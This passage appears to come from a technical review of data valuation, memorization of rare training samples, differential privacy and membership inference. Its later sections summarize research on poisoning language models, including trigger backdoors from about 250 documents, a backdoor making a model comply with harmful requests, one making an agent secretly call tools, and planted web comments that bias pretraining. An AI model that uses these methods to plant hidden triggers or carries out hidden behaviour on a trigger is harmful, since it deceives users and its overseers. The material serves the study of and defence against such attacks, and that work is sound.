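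The number of components replaces model performance. To score a sample, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much adding it to each subset of the other samples changes this number. They combine the absolute values of these changes using Shapley's weights, then divide each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1.

One of their examples has three strings, which are 1111, 0000 and 0001 when the length is four. The distance between two strings is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. The radius is 1, so only 0000 and 0001 are connected. With three samples, the Shapley weights for each sample are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each subset containing one other sample, and 1/3 for the subset containing both others.

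| Added string | Change with no others | Change with one other | Change with both others | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | 1 with 0000, 1 with 0001 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0000 | 1 | 1 with 1111, 0 with 0001 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 with 1111, 0 with 0000 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The isolated string always forms a new component, while each of the neighbouring strings does so only if the other is absent. Zhang and colleagues summarize a dataset by the entropy of its scores, the sum of −score × log(score). For the scores here, ½, ¼ and ¼, the entropy is ½ log 2 + 2 × ¼ log 4 = 1.5 log 2, or about 1.04. The entropy is largest, at log n, when all n samples have the same score.

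The absolute values matter when a sample joins components together. In a chain of three samples, adding the middle one to an empty set raises the number of components by 1, and adding it to the two ends lowers the number by 1. Without absolute values, these changes would cancel and give the middle sample a value of 0. With them, the weighted sums are 2/3 for the middle and 1/2 for each end, which normalize to scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. But the weighted sums add up to 5/3 for a graph with one component, so they no longer divide the component count among the samples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their version keeps the symmetry condition but gives up other Shapley axioms, including linearity.

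The method's scores differ from influence on a model. For the first example's inputs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, with a radius of 1, the first four form a chain and 20 is isolated, and the scores are 0.15, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.3. The sample at 20 ranks first, as it does in leave-one-out retraining, but it would have the same score if its label were 20, even though removing it would then leave the line unchanged. The two inner samples of the chain score higher than the outer two, although removing an inner sample changes the slope less.

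### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 6,000 random graphs of 8 to 14 nodes. They trained a neural network on 90% of the graphs to tell whether a graph had one, two or three components. They then scored every node in the remaining graphs and masked some of the nodes. Accuracy fell most, to between 40% and 50%, when they masked the highest-scoring nodes, and least when they masked the lowest-scoring ones. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%.

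The nodes, however, were parts of test inputs, and the training set stayed the same. The experiment measures how much a trained network's answer depends on parts of its input, not how much training samples influence the network. Masking can also change the correct answer. A node scores high because adding it tends to change the number of components, so removing it often does too. Zhang and colleagues do not mention recalculating the labels after masking. If they kept the original labels, even a network that counted perfectly would have lost accuracy.

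The second experiment compared three grammars, or rules for which strings of 0s and 1s are valid. Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of recurrent network, which read a string one digit at a time, to recognize valid strings of 2 to 13 digits. They repeated the training 20 times for each. The networks quickly learned two of the grammars, one that allows only 1s and another that restricts runs of 1s and 0s. The networks took much longer to learn the third, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s.

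Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the third grammar's higher entropy. At length four, though, that grammar has eight valid strings with equal scores, so its entropy is log 8, about 2.08, which is lower than the 2.29 they report for the grammar about runs. The order may differ for longer strings, but three grammars are a small sample. A simpler explanation is that in strings of even length, changing any one digit of a valid string makes it invalid, so a network has to track every digit. The experiment also compares whole datasets, so it can't show that a high-scoring string has more influence than a low-scoring one.

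Applying the method to real training sets would be difficult because the number of operations grows as n³2ⁿ, from about 45 million for a graph of 14 nodes to more than 10³⁶ for 100 samples. Sampling random orders, as Ghorbani and Zou did, would avoid most of this computation, and would not require retraining a model. Zhang and colleagues leave such approximations to future work.

### Equal scores and iid data

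With a very small radius every sample is isolated, and with a very large one every sample is connected to every other. The scores are equal in both cases, and Zhang and colleagues say that both correspond to the iid assumption. But the analyst chooses the radius, and changing it does not affect how the samples were drawn.

Three independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 are enough to test the claim. With a radius of 0.3, all three points are isolated 6.4% of the time and all are connected to one another 21.6% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, their scores are unequal even though the draws are iid. The points then form either a pair and an isolated point, with scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, or a chain, with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Conversely, points placed at equal distances around a circle have equal scores at every radius, although they are not random draws.

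## Why rare samples have more influence

Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. A collection of bird photographs may include thousands of pigeons and one nightjar. Independent draws reproduce this unevenness, so a rare kind of image often appears once or not at all. If it appears once, anything the model learns about it has to come from that sample. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyzes how this affects accuracy.

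Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar examples with the same label, such as photos of one species from one angle. Their frequencies are long-tailed if the rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the distribution. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is 1/2 as frequent as the most common, the third is 1/3 as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations, the most common one makes up 8.8% of the distribution.

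If we draw 50,000 iid samples from this distribution, about 4,390 of them come from the most common subpopulation. About 37,300 subpopulations don't appear at all. Of the 12,700 that do, about 8,500 appear exactly once, so these singletons make up 17% of the dataset. Although all the samples are iid draws from the same distribution, removing one of the 4,390 hardly matters, while removing a singleton removes everything the training data contained about its subpopulation.

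### A definition of memorization

Feldman defines how far a training algorithm memorizes the label of sample i as

memorization = P(model trained on all samples predicts label i) − P(model trained without sample i predicts label i)

where both predictions are for sample i's own input, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. For one of the pigeons, both might be 99%, which gives a memorization of 0. If 95% of models trained with the nightjar label it correctly but only 15% of those trained without it do, its memorization is 0.8. A model can therefore fit a label without memorizing it, as long as the other samples are enough to predict it.

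The expected memorization, averaged over the training set, essentially equals the generalization gap, much as in Hardt and Recht's result on average stability. For example, a model with 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new data has an average memorization of about 0.2. Feldman argues that on long-tailed data, a model can't get close to the best possible accuracy without memorization, although machine learning courses usually present memorization as the opposite of generalization.

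### Useful and useless singletons

A subpopulation with frequency 1/n appears about once in n training samples and also makes up 1/n of new data, so learning its label from that one sample can lower the error by up to 1/n. If the frequency is 1/n², learning the label lowers the error by at most 1/n², which is negligible when n is large. But a learner that has seen only one sample from a subpopulation can't tell which of the two frequencies it has.

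In one of Feldman's examples, half of the distribution consists of n/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/n, and the other half consists of n²/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/n². In a training set of n samples, about 0.18n subpopulations of the first kind and 0.5n of the second appear exactly once. Only the singletons of the first kind, 27% of the total, are worth memorizing. A learner who knew the frequencies could skip the other 73% with almost no loss of accuracy. A learner who doesn't know them has to memorize all the singletons or lose the accuracy gained from memorization on about 18% of new data.

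Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible algorithm with the same information. The frequency of a subpopulation picked at random is α, and the chance that exactly one of n draws comes from it is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. τ₁ is the average of all possible frequencies, weighted by this chance, so it is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. If a model gets that subpopulation's only sample wrong, τ₁ is also the share of new data it is expected to get wrong as a result.

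In the Zipf example, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and there are 0.17n singletons, so a model that gets all the singletons wrong has an excess error of about 8%. Feldman states about 7%, which fits a model that guesses among ten classes and gets about a tenth of the singletons right by luck. Even the best algorithm has an error of about 15%, because 17% of new data comes from subpopulations that never appeared in training.

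If a sample is the only one of its kind in the training set, fitting its label is the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though some of these labels will be wrong. This doesn't apply to a mislabelled image of a pigeon when the training set has thousands of other pigeon images, because the model can learn the correct label from those.

The error from ignoring singletons depends on how common their subpopulations are, as well as on the number of singletons. If every subpopulation were either very common or extremely rare, a dataset could be full of singletons and a model could ignore them all with little increase in error. The bound requires substantial weight at frequencies near 1/n. It also requires that fitting one sample changes predictions for the rest of its subpopulation, and that the other samples don't already reveal the label.

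In practice, a learner may have more information about a sample than how often something like it appeared. For example, a person can often see that a photograph has the wrong label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current frameworks for not distinguishing unusual but valid samples from noise. It describes checks that may separate the two, such as whether independently trained models agree about the sample. Where such checks work, a model could skip some of the useless samples that appear only once.

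### Measuring memorization on ImageNet

Real datasets don't come with a list of subpopulations, so nobody can check the bound directly. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead tests whether networks memorize many samples and whether those samples help them classify similar test images.

Leave-one-out retraining would have taken millions of training runs for 50,000 samples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained on a given sample with those trained without it. With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 are trained on any given sample and 600 are not, which keeps the standard error of each influence estimate below about 0.025. The same networks can be used to estimate the influence of every training sample on every test image. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection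 of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

Training on random subsets containing 70% of the data measures a sample's influence in a dataset 30% smaller than the real one, so a close copy no longer hides that influence completely. The copy is missing from about 30% of the subsets, so each of the two samples gets about 30% of the influence it would have without the other. Feldman and Zhang compare their measure to the Shapley value when the subsets contain half the data, but it is closer to the Banzhaf value.

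On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images were thus more useful than average, although they included mislabelled pictures and outliers. But the difference was only about 0.8 points, and both drops were small for a loss of nearly a third of the training set.

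The results for language are similar. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports that the most memorized samples tend to be atypical in two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Much of the memorization happens before the network's final layer. For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also trained only the final layer on each subset, using features from a network already trained on the full training set. Only 38 images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the entire network. Leaving an image out of the final layer's training does not remove what the earlier layers learned from it, so influence estimates that use only the final layer can miss most of the memorization.

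### Test images that depend on one training image

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. The training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and training on it had to raise the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in a pair | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
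|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs in which a training image strongly influences a test image, as the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples per class. On ImageNet, 89% of the strongly influenced test images had only one such training image.

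For the other 97% of ImageNet's test images, no memorized training image of the same class had an effect that large. Many probably belong to well-represented subpopulations, where any one sample is replaceable. Some may depend on a few similar images, so that removing one has little effect while the others remain. Others may resemble nothing in the training set, so no sample helps. Some influences also fall just below the threshold of 15 points. Feldman and Zhang chose that threshold because two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks agreed on about 82% of the pairs when it was used. Single samples therefore determine some predictions on ImageNet, but probably not most.

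The most influential training images in CIFAR-100 improve accuracy on specific test images and have almost no effect on the rest. Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that appeared in a high-influence pair with a test image, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images in the pairs. Those 888 images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost.

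Some of the greater influence of rare samples comes from violations of the iid assumption. Image pairs with influences above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same shoot. But over 80% of the pairs had influences below 0.4, and most of those showed similar things in pictures from different sources. Independent draws from a long-tailed distribution would produce such pairs too.

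### Near-duplicates share their influence

A training image looks more influential when the test set contains a near-duplicate of it, and less influential when the training set does. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the second effect in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their data contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer texts and another 100 in five versions each, the original and four copies that each had one token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the texts, and computed the influence of every text on every other.

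| | Unique texts | Texts with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the training answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

When an answer had five near-duplicate versions, a model trained without one of them had still trained on two of the other four, on average. Adding the missing version therefore changed little, and its self-influence was about a third of a unique text's. But when given the question, the models reproduced answers with near-duplicates much more closely than unique answers. A text can therefore have a low memorization score in Feldman's sense even when the model repeats it almost word for word.

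The ratio in the second row separated the two groups better than self-influence did. Meeus and colleagues used this ratio to find natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. One image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and an almost identical image had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

Duplication also increases memorization at larger scales. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on data with duplicates generate about ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on data with exact and near-duplicates removed. According to *Merlin* (2026), near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies. Repetition therefore makes a model more likely to reproduce a text, even though a rare sample has more influence individually.

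### Rare features in new combinations

In Feldman's model, a memorized sample helps only with its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with inputs that don't resemble it as a whole. The proof is for a linear model in which every sample combines a few features and most features are rare. If a rare feature appears once, alongside common features that the model has already learned, the model can learn its effect from that one sample. It can then predict correctly when two such features appear together for the first time.

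They also tested neural networks that had to add up the values of three images, mostly handwritten digits. The training data included ten characters from other alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each appearing once. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. A network that processed the images separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, which prevented it from memorizing the training data, its test loss was 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay, so memorization was not enough without a suitable architecture.

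Weight decay affects more than memorization, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of memorization. The networks and task were also small. But if larger models combine rare features in the same way, counting similar pairs of training and test images, as Feldman and Zhang did, would miss some of the influence of rare samples.

### Limiting the influence of any one sample

Learning theory and privacy both give reasons to limit the influence of a single sample. An algorithm has uniform stability γ if changing any one training sample changes the probabilities of its predictions, on any input, by at most γ. A small γ guarantees a small generalization gap. It also limits the memorization of every sample to at most γ, so the algorithm can't fit a singleton whose label is unpredictable from the rest of the data.

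Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about whether a particular sample was in the training data, or what it contained. A randomized training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets Z and Z′ that differ in one sample, and any set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(Z) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Z′) is in S) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one sample can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and a model trained without a sample has a 10% chance of guessing that sample's label. With ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, training on the sample can raise that chance to at most 60%, so the sample's memorization can't exceed 0.5.

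The usual way to train neural networks with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent with two changes. First, it limits the length of each sample's gradient g to a threshold C:

clipped gradient = g / max(1, length of g / C)

If the clipping threshold C is 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, and one of length 10 shrinks to length 1. This reduces the second sample's influence from 20 times the first's to twice the first's. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 100, no sample can directly move the parameters by more than 0.001 in one step.

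DP-SGD also adds random noise at every step, because with clipping alone, an observer who knew all the other samples could still detect the small movement one sample causes. The noise is large enough compared with C to hide that sample's contribution. The privacy loss adds up over the steps, and developers track the total to calculate ε.

A singleton tends to have a large gradient because the model keeps getting it wrong and few other samples push the parameters in the same direction. Clipping therefore reduces its influence the most, which is the opposite of giving rare groups extra weight. The noise has little effect on what the model learns about pigeons because thousands of similar gradients add up, but it can easily mask the nightjar's single clipped gradient.

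### The cost to rare groups

Feldman calculated how much limiting memorization increases error for groups of different sizes. The values in the table are for ten classes, Zipf frequencies and a maximum memorization of 0.5.

| Samples | Subpopulations | Lowest achievable error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
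| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset of 60,000 samples combines the groups in the first two rows, the same limit reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one. A group can also lose more accuracy than another of the same size because it is more varied, as in the third row.

Experiments mostly agree, but not always. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) recount that Bagdasaryan and co-authors first showed in 2019 that private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others, and that later work found this even in over-represented groups if their gradients were large. In 2023 de Oliveira and co-authors suggested that the problem came mainly from reusing settings chosen for non-private training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets and found that choosing settings specifically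 for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but didn't reliably remove the gap between groups. The result also depended on the dataset and the measure. In an income-prediction task, privacy widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

Most of these experiments used ε = 5, which allows an outcome to become up to 148 times as likely. In the ten-label example, that would permit a memorization of up to 0.89, so the formal guarantee alone can't explain much of the lost accuracy. The training procedure probably explains more of it. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) analyses DP-SGD in a two-layer network. It proves, under fairly strong assumptions about the data, that clipping slows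 the learning of patterns specific to individual samples and that noise disrupts it. The resulting error is much larger on long-tailed examples than on the data as a whole, and the paper's experiments with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are consistent with this.

Developers can reduce the harm to minority groups by changing how they clip gradients. Adaptive methods adjust the clipping threshold during training, but if it falls too low, they suppress the gradients of these groups. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a minimum threshold and reports better accuracy for the worst-off classes.

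### Are valuable samples easier to attack?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a sample was in a model's training set. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (Wen, Backes and Zhang, 2025) ranked training images by their Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model and attacked networks trained on them. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of images outside the training set, the attack detected the most valuable CIFAR-10 images 10.2 times as often as the least valuable. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio was 27.9. Two other attacks, which infer hidden attributes or reconstruct training data, showed no clear difference.

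The valuable images in this study were mostly typical ones, which tended to have low loss and lie far from the boundaries between classes, so the result isn't further evidence that rare samples are the most exposed. The attack flags images far from a boundary, and easy images lie far from it whether or not the model trained on them, so part of the difference may reflect how easy the images were. Wen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Carlini and co-authors in which outliers were the most vulnerable. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the valuable images are useful for the whole test set, while the outliers are samples that the model has to memorize.

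Carlini and co-authors also found that after they removed the most vulnerable samples, others that had been safe became vulnerable. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues removed the 10,000 most valuable CIFAR-10 images, about 99% of the next 10,000 rose in value. Removing samples makes similar ones rarer, which may explain both findings.

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that the difference in privacy risk between groups shrinks as the privacy guarantee becomes stricter. Limiting each sample's influence can therefore make privacy risk more equal, even though it reduces accuracy most for rare groups.

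## Data poisoning with very few samples

Data poisoning means changing or adding training samples in order to change how the trained model behaves. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, write the distribution of a poisoned training set as a mixture:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of clean data, Q is the distribution of poisoned samples, and ε is the share of the data pool that comes from Q. If a developer draws training samples at random from this pool without knowing which are poisoned, the samples are still iid, but they come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Users give the model inputs from P, so the training distribution differs from the one the model meets in use.

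If the loss is between 0 and 1, replacing P with the mixture changes the expected loss of any fixed model by at most ε. This bound applies to an average, so even a small ε barely constrains the loss on particular inputs. A backdoor is a behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Inputs with that phrase have almost no probability under P, so a model with a backdoor can have almost the same risk as one without it. Learning the backdoor lowers the loss on the poisoned samples and need not raise it on the others, so minimizing the empirical risk slightly favours learning it.

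### One altered image

Koh and Liang used influence functions to show how much altering a single training sample can affect a model's predictions. They took an existing image network, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for a change to one training image that was too small to see but would make the retrained model get that test image wrong. They succeeded for 335, or 57%. When they altered two training images for each test image, they flipped 77% of the predictions, and when they altered ten, they flipped all but one.

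Koh and Liang attacked each test image separately, with a different training set each time, so the 57% does not mean that one altered image ruined more than half of a model's predictions. Training only the last layer made the attack easier, because the model was in effect a logistic regression on fixed features, and the frozen layers magnified the alterations. An altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about as much as that average distance when measured in the features.

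In a separate test, altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. The image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model had lower confidence in its label than in that of any other training image. The image's high loss made altering it effective.

Koh and Liang expected such attacks to become harder as the number of training samples grows. But in later experiments on backdoors in language models, the amount of clean data often made little difference.

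### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents linked a trigger to nonsense text, so a model with a successful backdoor would produce nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

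Souly and colleagues tested each model by comparing the text it generated with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model (at 20 tokens per parameter). The share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model, but the effect was similar. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

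These runs changed the model's size along with the amount of clean data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the effect of adding clean data and explain part of the result. The extra runs with half and twice the data are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because they changed the amount of clean data while keeping the model's size fixed.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a single model, the open model Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training with poisoned samples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack was about equally successful at every share when the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest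 that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the backdoor, and that batches with many poisoned samples provide fewer updates per poisoned sample.

They then poisoned copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean data. With the same learning rate, all three copies learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, so training on four times as much clean data beforehand gave no extra protection.

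### Fine-tuning and the order of the data

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. For a given number of poisoned samples, raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total.

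The formulas Souly and colleagues fitted to these results imply that the number of poisoned samples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a dataset 100 times larger requires about three more for Llama and about five more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same range. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the rate by a factor of 16 in GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

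The number of poisoned samples predicted the result well only when they were shuffled among the clean ones. If Llama was trained on all the poisoned samples first, the clean samples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. If the poisoned samples came last, the result depended on how many there were and on whether the learning rate had already fallen. Changing the order of the same samples can therefore greatly change their effects, as with the two MNIST images whose influence depended on which came first.

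Clean training after the poisoning also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, although slowly. In Llama, about 100,000 clean samples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Training on direct counterexamples worked much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor succeeded much less often after training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers, and its success rate was below 30% after at least 100. Similar training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. Clean data could therefore give a lot of protection when it came after the poison, although it gave little when mixed with it.

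After pretraining, developers train a language model further to make it a helpful and safe assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of that process. They also tested only simple behaviours, in models far smaller than the largest in use.

The number 250 is not a general threshold either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor meant to make an agent secretly call software tools. No run reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 samples. The number of poisoned samples again predicted success better than their share of the data did, but near the threshold the outcome depended on the random seed.

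### When the share matters

Halder and colleagues studied a different outcome, the damage that poisoning does to a model's predictions on clean text. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using various shares of poisoned tokens, and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

increase ≈ C × ε^a

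Halving the poisoned share halves the damage if the exponent a is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2. The measured exponents were generally not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

Halder and colleagues show why this is unexpected. Suppose the loss is smooth and training on clean data reaches a minimum θ₀ where the loss curves upward in every direction. Adding a small share of poison moves the minimum by approximately

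−ε H⁻¹g

where H is the Hessian of the clean loss and g is the gradient of the poison's loss minus that of the clean loss at θ₀. This is the influence function again, applied to a whole distribution instead of one sample. The clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so a movement proportional to ε raises it in proportion to ε². A fractional exponent means that at least one of the assumptions fails.

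They propose that rare examples are responsible, and analyze a regression in which each sample carries information about only one of many coefficients. The regression method clips extreme values, and the best clipping threshold balances the information lost from rare clean samples against the effect of the poison. With ample data, every coefficient has many clean samples and a small share of poisoned ones, so the poison is diluted. With few samples per coefficient, most coefficients have no poisoned samples, but a single poisoned sample can dominate the estimate of the coefficient it affects.

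For one distribution of rare examples in this model, the damage is proportional to the poisoned share ε when data are ample and to √ε when they are scarce. Reducing ε to a hundredth of its value therefore reduces the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second. Simulations confirm these exponents for the regression. Applying the explanation to language models requires further assumptions, including one about how long training lasts relative to the amount of poison.

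The share of poisoned samples can determine one outcome while their number determines another. As a simple example of the first case, suppose a model predicts the mean of its training samples, which are 250 poisoned samples with the value 1 and clean samples with the value 0. With 10,000 clean samples the prediction is 0.024, and with a million it is 0.00025. The share determines the prediction here because the clean samples affect the same mean as the poisoned ones.

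Now suppose the model has a separate weight for a trigger that appears only in poisoned samples. Clean samples have a gradient of zero for that weight, like the emails that lacked the rare word. If training uses batches of a fixed size and passes through the data once, each poisoned sample moves the weight by a similar amount however many clean batches surround it. The final weight then depends on the number of poisoned samples. (An algorithm that exactly minimized the average loss plus a fixed penalty on the weight would behave differently, because each sample's weight in the average shrinks as the dataset grows.)

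In a real network, no parameter is used only for the trigger, which is probably why later clean training can weaken a backdoor. But the example shows that the two sets of findings are compatible, because Halder and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, where poisoned and clean samples compete, while Souly and colleagues measured behaviour after a trigger phrase, where the clean data had almost no effect.

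### Planted comments

A few poisoned documents are a practical danger only if they reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders post as public comments would get there. They planted comments in saved copies of web pages, not on real sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. A standard text-extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that remove unsuitable documents. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed.

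At that rate, placing 250 comments in a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. It is unclear whether 250 would be enough, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed nonsense but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. The estimate comes from a single filtering process, and other developers' filters may remove more or less.

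To measure the effect, they trained language models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The tuning data contained no poison. The token counts are calculated from the poisoned share and about 40 training tokens per parameter.

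| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase before tuning | Increase after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 260 million | 0.01% | 1.0 million | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
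| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 260 million | 0.1% | 10.4 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, but the effect before tuning follows the number of poisoned tokens more closely. At a share of 0.001%, the effect nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, which read 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The effect stops growing above a few million poisoned tokens. This evidence is only suggestive because model size also varies, but it fits the results for backdoors, even though these claims had no trigger.

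Instruction tuning weakened the effect, and more so in larger models. At the highest share, about 40% of the increase remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. The test used only 20 new statements for each of three pairs of companies, so the two or three points that remained in the largest model are hard to distinguish from noise. This study and the counterexamples for German suggest that the danger of poisoned pretraining data depends heavily on later training.

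### Clean data that activates a poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also make a backdoor appear, whereas the experiments so far suggest that it leaves a backdoor alone or weakens it. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these samples. When "Michael" asked the fine-tuned model ordinary questions, it never answered in German.

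When they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. It still answered everyone else in English. (Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait through apparently unrelated data if the second model starts from the same parameters.)

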